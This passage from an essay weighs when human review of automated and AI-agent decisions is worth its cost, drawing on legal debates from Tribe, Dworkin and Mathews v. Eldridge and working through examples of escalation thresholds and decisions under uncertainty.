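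Insisting on human decisions can make results worse. In 2018, community pressure led Flint, Michigan, to replace a highly effective machine-learning tool for finding defective water pipes with human judgement, and the city's success rate fell sharply. The argument from dignity is weak in this case because choosing where to dig is a judgement about pipes rather than people.

The objection has more force in another of Huq's examples. An automated background check wrongly flagged an Arkansas woman, Catherine Taylor, who was then refused federal housing assistance. The error came to light only when one conscientious person looked into the result. Even a well-calibrated system makes some errors, and people in Taylor's position need a way to get them corrected. *The Right to Contest AI* (Kaminski and Urban, 2021) proposes an individual right to challenge AI decisions, modelled on due process. This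 right would help Taylor without requiring a person to make every first decision.

A right to a well-calibrated decision also depends on having enough data. Huq considers machine decisions feasible where a decision is made often and there are enough past cases to predict well. A firm that dismisses two people a year can't check whether its agent's recommendations are calibrated, so it has good reason to leave dismissals to a person.

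A person may sign off on a decision without giving it much attention. AUSPUBLAW's *Reason Giving Without Reasoners* (2025) discusses Nevada's plan to have AI recommend rulings on unemployment benefits from hearing transcripts and documents. The plan was meant to cut the time for a ruling from three hours to five minutes. At least one human referee would review each recommendation and then sign or revise it. If the five minutes include that review, the referee would hardly have time to read the transcript.

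In *The Right to a Human Decision*, Adam-Prassl (2026) concludes that the right has failed both to ensure accuracy and to protect dignity, and calls for other legal ways to support human agency. This is a reason for companies to specify the reviewer's duties and powers, such as reading the affected person's reply and being able to reverse the decision.

### Costs that are easy to count

Tribe also objected that people who use a formula fill in the quantities they can measure and leave out the rest, which has the same effect as setting the rest to zero. The answer looks exact, so people trust it more than they should.

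His main example came from Finkelstein and Fairley, two advocates of using statistics in court. They imagined a man accused of killing his girlfriend with a knife. The other evidence gives a 25% chance that he did it, and a palm print on the knife matches his, as it would for one person in 1,000. They used Bayes' theorem, a formula for updating a probability on new evidence, to calculate a 99.7% chance that he was the killer.

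Tribe pointed out two hidden assumptions: that the man would certainly have left a matching print if he were the killer, and that an innocent man's print could match only by coincidence. But a killer might wear gloves or wipe the knife, and someone else might have framed the man by using his knife. When Tribe allowed a 10% chance that the killer would leave no print and a 10% chance of framing, the probability of guilt fell to 75%. He suspected that Finkelstein and Fairley had overlooked framing because it was awkward to fit into their formula.

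Justice Brennan made a related complaint about Mathews, though the majority had calculated very little. In his dissent from the U.S. Supreme Court's decision, he argued that Congress, by granting disability benefits without a test of need, had presumed that recipients needed the money, and that it was not the Court's role to belittle that need. He also thought it irrelevant that a worker who lost benefits could apply for other public help.

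Figures that the U.S. Supreme Court cited in a footnote partly support Brennan. In 1965, disabled workers' families had an average of $4,862 in cash, stocks and bonds, but the median was only $940, or about four months of the median family income. The wait for a hearing exceeded a year. The figures exclude homes and cars, and the majority acknowledged that these families typically had modest resources. Even so, a judge who looked only at the average would have badly underestimated the hardship.

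The best reply to Tribe comes from his own example, in which he exposed the possibilities missing from the formula by adding them to it. He credited the decision theorist Howard Raiffa with pointing this out, and explained that he objected to the formal use of mathematics at trial, not to mathematical analysis in general. He also allowed that a professional body with enough skill and time might avoid giving too much weight to what can be counted, though he thought a jury would not.

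Posner (1999), in *An Economic Approach to the Law of Evidence*, partly agrees. He uses Bayes' theorem to evaluate rules of evidence but would not teach judges or jurors to apply it, because he expects this would cause "endless confusion". LLRX's *Calculating Justice* (2013) quotes more recent writers who think that courts can't avoid mathematics, since so much forensic evidence depends on data, and that they should make sure the mathematics is sound.

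A company that sets a review policy is writing a rule, not judging one defendant, and it can revise the rule later. Tribe was somewhat more hopeful about using mathematics to write rules, but he still expected hard-to-measure quantities to get too little weight. The company can reduce this danger by listing what it left out and calculating how large the omission would have to be to change the decision.

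For example, reviewing the customer emails lost $2.47 per email on the earlier figures and caught one wrong email in every 100 reviewed. Review would be worthwhile if a wrong email did at least $247 of harm that the company had not counted. Sending an outdated catalogue probably doesn't do that much extra harm, but sending a debt reminder to a customer's employer could easily do more.

### Harms that money can't balance

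In his 1981 essay *Principle, Policy, Procedure*, the legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin distinguished the bare harm of a punishment, such as the loss of liberty, from the moral harm of suffering it unjustly. An innocent prisoner may suffer only as much as a guilty one but is also the victim of an injustice, which a calculation that counts only suffering and expense leaves out.

Some critics go further and argue that moral harm can't be added to the calculation. Philosophers call two values incommensurable if no common scale measures both. If injustice and money are incommensurable, it makes no sense to ask whether the wages saved are large enough to balance a wrongful punishment.

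Tribe feared that making such trades openly would also damage a community's ideals. Suppose a community's rules convict 500 of every 1,000 guilty defendants and six of every 1,000 innocent ones, while looser rules would convict 800 and 12. If half of all defendants are guilty, the looser rules convict one more innocent person for every 50 more guilty ones. A community that calculates this and chooses the looser rules can hardly keep insisting that it never sacrifices the innocent for social gain.

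However, a community that chose the looser rules by instinct would convict the same innocent people. Any affordable procedure implies some rate of exchange between errors and costs, and stating the rate lets people challenge it. Dworkin thought people had a right to procedures that gave moral harm its proper weight, and the same weight in every case, but not to the most accurate trial possible at any cost.

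Written figures help people check whether an organization treats similar errors consistently. If a company will spend $1,800 to prevent a wrong dismissal at head office but only $200 to prevent one at its warehouse, the warehouse workers can object to that specific difference.

Inaccurate verdicts can also do moral harm to people on both sides of a case. Shaviro's *Statistical Probability Evidence and the Appearance of Justice* gives the example of a rape trial in which the defendant claims the victim consented. A false conviction punishes an innocent man, while a false acquittal may unjustly humiliate the victim. A court that refuses useful evidence to protect its ideals may therefore commit more of the injustices it wants to avoid.

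Even if a policy implies a price for a harm, nobody may deliberately cause the harm to save that amount. If a city decides not to build a $20 million crash barrier that would probably save one life, it doesn't follow that the city may kill someone to save $20 million. Similarly, a company may accept a small risk that its fraud checks will accuse an innocent customer, but it may not accuse a customer it knows is innocent to make a profit.

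A company can respect this limit by setting some protections before it calculates anything. It might require a person to check the evidence and hear the other side before an agent accuses anyone of fraud or dismisses them. The company would then use the review rule to allocate the remaining review time.

Most agent errors don't need this treatment, because money can largely make up for losses such as an overpaid invoice or an afternoon's work. But repaying someone who was falsely accused of fraud doesn't undo the months they spent under suspicion.

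### Numbers chosen to fit the answer

A calculation is only as good as its inputs, and the person who chooses them often wants a particular answer. If there is little evidence for any of the inputs, that person can adjust them until the calculation gives that answer.

Tribe describes a California robbery trial in which the prosecutor did something close to this and won a conviction. Witnesses had described a blonde white woman with a ponytail and a Black man with a beard and moustache in a yellow car. The prosecutor had a mathematics instructor assume, without evidence, a probability for each of six features, such as one in ten for a partly yellow car. He multiplied these to get one in 12 million and told the jury that this was the chance that the couple on trial were innocent.

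Turan's study found that escalating almost everything had the lowest cost, but this result depends heavily on the assumption that missing a dangerous action costs 50 times as much as escalating a safe one. For a perfect reviewer, the 2% cut-off for escalating would rise to about 17% if a miss cost 5 times as much, and fall to 0.2% if it cost 500 times as much.

Changing the ratio can also reverse the policy for a whole set of actions, so whoever sets it in effect chooses the policy. Suppose 100 of an agent's 10,000 actions are dangerous, and escalating a safe one costs $1. Escalating everything to a perfect reviewer costs $9,900. Escalating nothing costs $5,000 if missing a dangerous action costs 50 times as much as escalating a safe one, but $20,000 if it costs 200 times as much.

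Judges can disagree about inputs in the same way. In *A Re-evaluation of Mathews v. Eldridge in Light of Administrative Shortcomings*, Kubitschek applied the Mathews test to the same disability benefits and reached the opposite result. The Court had assumed that officials judged cases in good faith under the law. But the Social Security Administration had a policy of disregarding appeals court rulings it disagreed with, except for the people who had won those cases. Kubitschek argued that this made wrongful cut-offs much more likely, so recipients should get a hearing before losing their benefits. In 1983, Congress had temporarily let recipients keep their benefits until a hearing decision, because the cut-offs had caused hardship and were unpopular.

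The best defence of numbers is that people can check them and find mistakes. California's Supreme Court reversed the robbery conviction after finding four faults in the prosecutor's argument. He had no evidence for his probabilities, and he should not have multiplied them, because the features overlapped. The witnesses might have been wrong, or the robbers disguised. And even if one couple in 12 million had all six features, the couple on trial might not be the only one, since among 12 million possible couples there would be a 41% chance that at least one other couple matched. If the prosecutor had only told the jury that such couples were extremely rare, his mistakes would have been much harder to identify.

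Kubitschek could likewise point to the assumption that had failed. A company can make such challenges easier by recording who chose each input and why, and by having someone outside the project estimate the harm before anyone calculates the result.

Whoever does the calculation can also choose inputs that favour the side they expect to lose. In Van Harken, the Seventh Circuit assumed that police attendance would halve the number of wrong findings, which helped the drivers' case. The court later said that an officer's absence would usually help drivers, who would have the last word. If that is right, the true benefit of attendance was even smaller than the $1.38 the court calculated, and the city's case was stronger. This makes it harder to suspect the judges of deciding first and adding the figures afterwards, even though they admitted that their calculations were "inexact, to say the least"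 and thought the conclusion "pretty obvious without them".

### When nobody knows the odds

Even an honest estimate can mislead. Putting the error probability at 1% implies evidence against 0.1% and 10%, and there may be none for a new agent doing a new kind of work. Averaging the possible error rates doesn't help, because the company would first have to say how likely each one is. Under this deep uncertainty, as decision theorists call it, a single figure hides the possibility that the best review policy depends on an error rate nobody knows.

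Often, though, a range is enough to decide. The table varies three inputs together for the database deletion and the customer email. The error probability and the harm each range from half the original guess to double it, and the catch rate ranges from 25% to 75%.

| | Database deletion | Customer email |
|---|---|---|
| Harm prevented per review, all three inputs low | $12.50 | $0.50 |
| Harm prevented per review, original guesses | $100 | $4 |
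| Harm prevented per review, all three inputs high | $600 | $24 |
| Cost of review, with false alarms | About $6.50 | About $6.50 |
| Is review worth its cost? | Yes, throughout | Depends on the inputs |

People who disagree about all three inputs for the deletion can still agree to review it if they accept these ranges. For the email, changing one input can reverse the answer. If a wrong email costs $800 instead of $400, review prevents $8 of harm and is worth its cost.

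Such a reversal also shows the company what to investigate. If it sends 10,000 of these emails a year and a wrong one really costs $800, it loses about $15,000 a year by going without review. Spending $2,000 to find out what happened after 50 past errors would be sensible.

Sometimes the company can't narrow the range before it has to decide. Suppose the error probability for a new agent's deletions is somewhere between 0.01% and 5%, and the other inputs are as before. Review wastes about $5.50 per deletion at the low end, while skipping it loses about $494 per deletion at the high end. If the company wants to limit its worst possible mistake, it should review the deletions, and it can decide this without estimating how likely either end is.

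Someone who wants more review can also manipulate this approach, because they can always imagine a worse case. So the company should ask for evidence for the ends of the range, such as the highest error rate that earlier agents had on similar work.

A ranking can still be right when the estimates contain much larger mistakes. If every estimate of harm in the earlier example were ten times too high, the reviewer should still read destructive operations first and configuration changes second. Even without figures, the reviewer should read one action before another if it is more likely to be wrong, would do more harm, has errors that are easier to spot and takes no longer to check. A ranking is enough to decide what to read next, but not how many reviewers to hire, because that depends on whether another hour of review would prevent $30 of loss or $300.
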